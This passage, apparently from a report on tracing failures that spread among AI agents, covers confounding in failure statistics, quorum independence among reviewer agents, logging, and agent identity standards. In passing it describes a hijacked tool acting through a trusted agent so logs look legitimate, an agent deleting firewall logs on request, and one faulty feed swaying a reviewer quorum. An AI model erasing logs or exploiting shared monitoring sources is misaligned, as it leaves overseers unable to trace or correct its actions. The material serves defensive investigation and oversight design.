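The task explains the whole difference in failure rate between agents that read the file and agents that didn't, because within each task the two groups failed equally often. Agents failed 30% of the time on task A and 2.5% of the time on task B. Agents on task A were also far more likely to read the file, perhaps because it concerned their work. They made up 80% of the readers but only 5% of the other agents. The readers' overall failure rate is therefore 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 2.5% = 24.5%, and the other agents' rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2.5% = 3.9%.

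Social scientists face this problem when they study whether friends influence each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) names two sources of confusion. People who are already alike tend to become friends, and friends tend to share surroundings that affect them both. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observation generally cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions or a record of all the traits that matter.

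An operator is better placed than a social scientist, because the operator chose many of the agents' traits and can look them up. In the example, the investigator could separate the tasks only because somebody had recorded them. Otherwise, the file would still look like the cause.

The table doesn't rule out the file as a cause either. Only 40 task A agents had not read it, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates between the two groups is wide, from about −16 to +16 percentage points. The file could therefore have raised the failure rate considerably without the table showing it. On task B, only one agent that had read the file failed, so the investigator can learn very little from that task.

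Some agents that had not read the file may still have received its contents second-hand. If an agent that had read the file summarised it in a group chat, the 12 other task A agents that failed might have picked up the behaviour there, so it could have spread despite the equal rates. The investigator would have to search the messages those 12 agents received. The investigator would also have to check the order of events, because if an agent failed on Monday and read the file on Tuesday, the file did not cause that failure.

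Separating agents by task can be a mistake. If agents choose their own tasks and reading the file led them to choose task A, the file caused the extra failures through that choice. Comparing agents within each task would then remove the effect the investigator was looking for. The times at which agents read the file and took up the task would show whether this was possible.

The operator could settle much of this with an experiment that gives fresh copies of the agent task A and adds the file to the input of a randomly chosen half. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 30% to 40% would require about 350 runs in each half. If the file did raise the failure rate, the operator would have to check whether the agents that read it wrote things that made other agents fail. If they didn't, the file would be a harmful document that an agent happened to write, and there would be no outbreak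 to contain.

The investigator would still have to explain why task A goes wrong so often. The task may be hard, or its agents may share a broken tool or a poisoned web page. Replacing these one at a time in repeated runs would show which matters.

### Counting shared sources

When several agents make the same mistake, investigators need to know how many separate causes there are. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) lists how a system counts reports with a common origin among four places where group decisions break down. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* considers panels of agents that vote on whether to allow an action, and defines κ_E as the smallest number of faulty sources that could together reach enough of the panel to approve it.

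Suppose an action needs approval from three of five reviewer agents, and three of them read the same monitoring feed. One fault in the feed can reach all three, so κ_E is 1. Adding reviewers doesn't raise κ_E if three approvals are still enough, because the same three can still approve. More generally, if an action needs *m* approvals and no source reaches more than *r* reviewers, κ_E is at least *m*/*r*.

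The same arithmetic could help someone investigating agent failures. If 49 agents have failed and no document, tool or prompt reached more than ten of them, shared inputs could explain all the failures only if at least five sources had gone wrong at about the same time. Spread from agent to agent would then be more plausible, and so would a fault in the model if all 49 ran on the same one.

The result depends on how far back the records trace the agents' sources. Two agents that query separate services have only one independent source if both services read the same database. An unrecorded common source can only make the agents look more independent than they are. The evidence for the method so far is mathematical proofs and simulations, plus a set of 120 tasks for others to try with real models.

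### Logs and identifiers

Investigators can make these comparisons only if they can tell which agent did what. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns against sharing secret keys among several agents. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool and acts through a trusted purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because they record the actions under that agent's name. In another, an agent with permission to install software updates also deletes the firewall's logs because somebody asks it to. Operators therefore need to store logs where the agents can't change them.

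Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent, including any helpers it starts, its own lasting identifier, and logging each action, handoff and intermediate result. They also suggest logging what each agent inferred from the messages it received, to help investigators find where an invention began. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that estimating failure rates in the field requires records of exposure as well as outcomes. In the worked example, those records would include the 151 readers that did not fail.

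NIST, the US standards agency, has made the most formal proposal. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a project to identify agents, link their actions to human users, and track where their prompts and data came from. The project would at first cover only agents inside organisations, not outside agents from untrusted sources. An organisation could then trace a behaviour among its own agents, but might be unable to trace one that arrived from another company's agent. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November 2026 talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

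Another approach would trace an unknown agent without relying on an identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests planting "canaries", subtle properties such as a particular style, in text that the agent will read. A small program then looks for signs of them in the model's internal activity. Only whoever runs the model can see that activity, so investigators would need the model provider's help.

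Commercial products lag behind these proposals. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers that let websites recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from. Ten showed users detailed records of what they had done, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when a user reached a limit. These counts describe what companies had made public by the end of 2025, and some companies may keep fuller logs that they don't show to customers.
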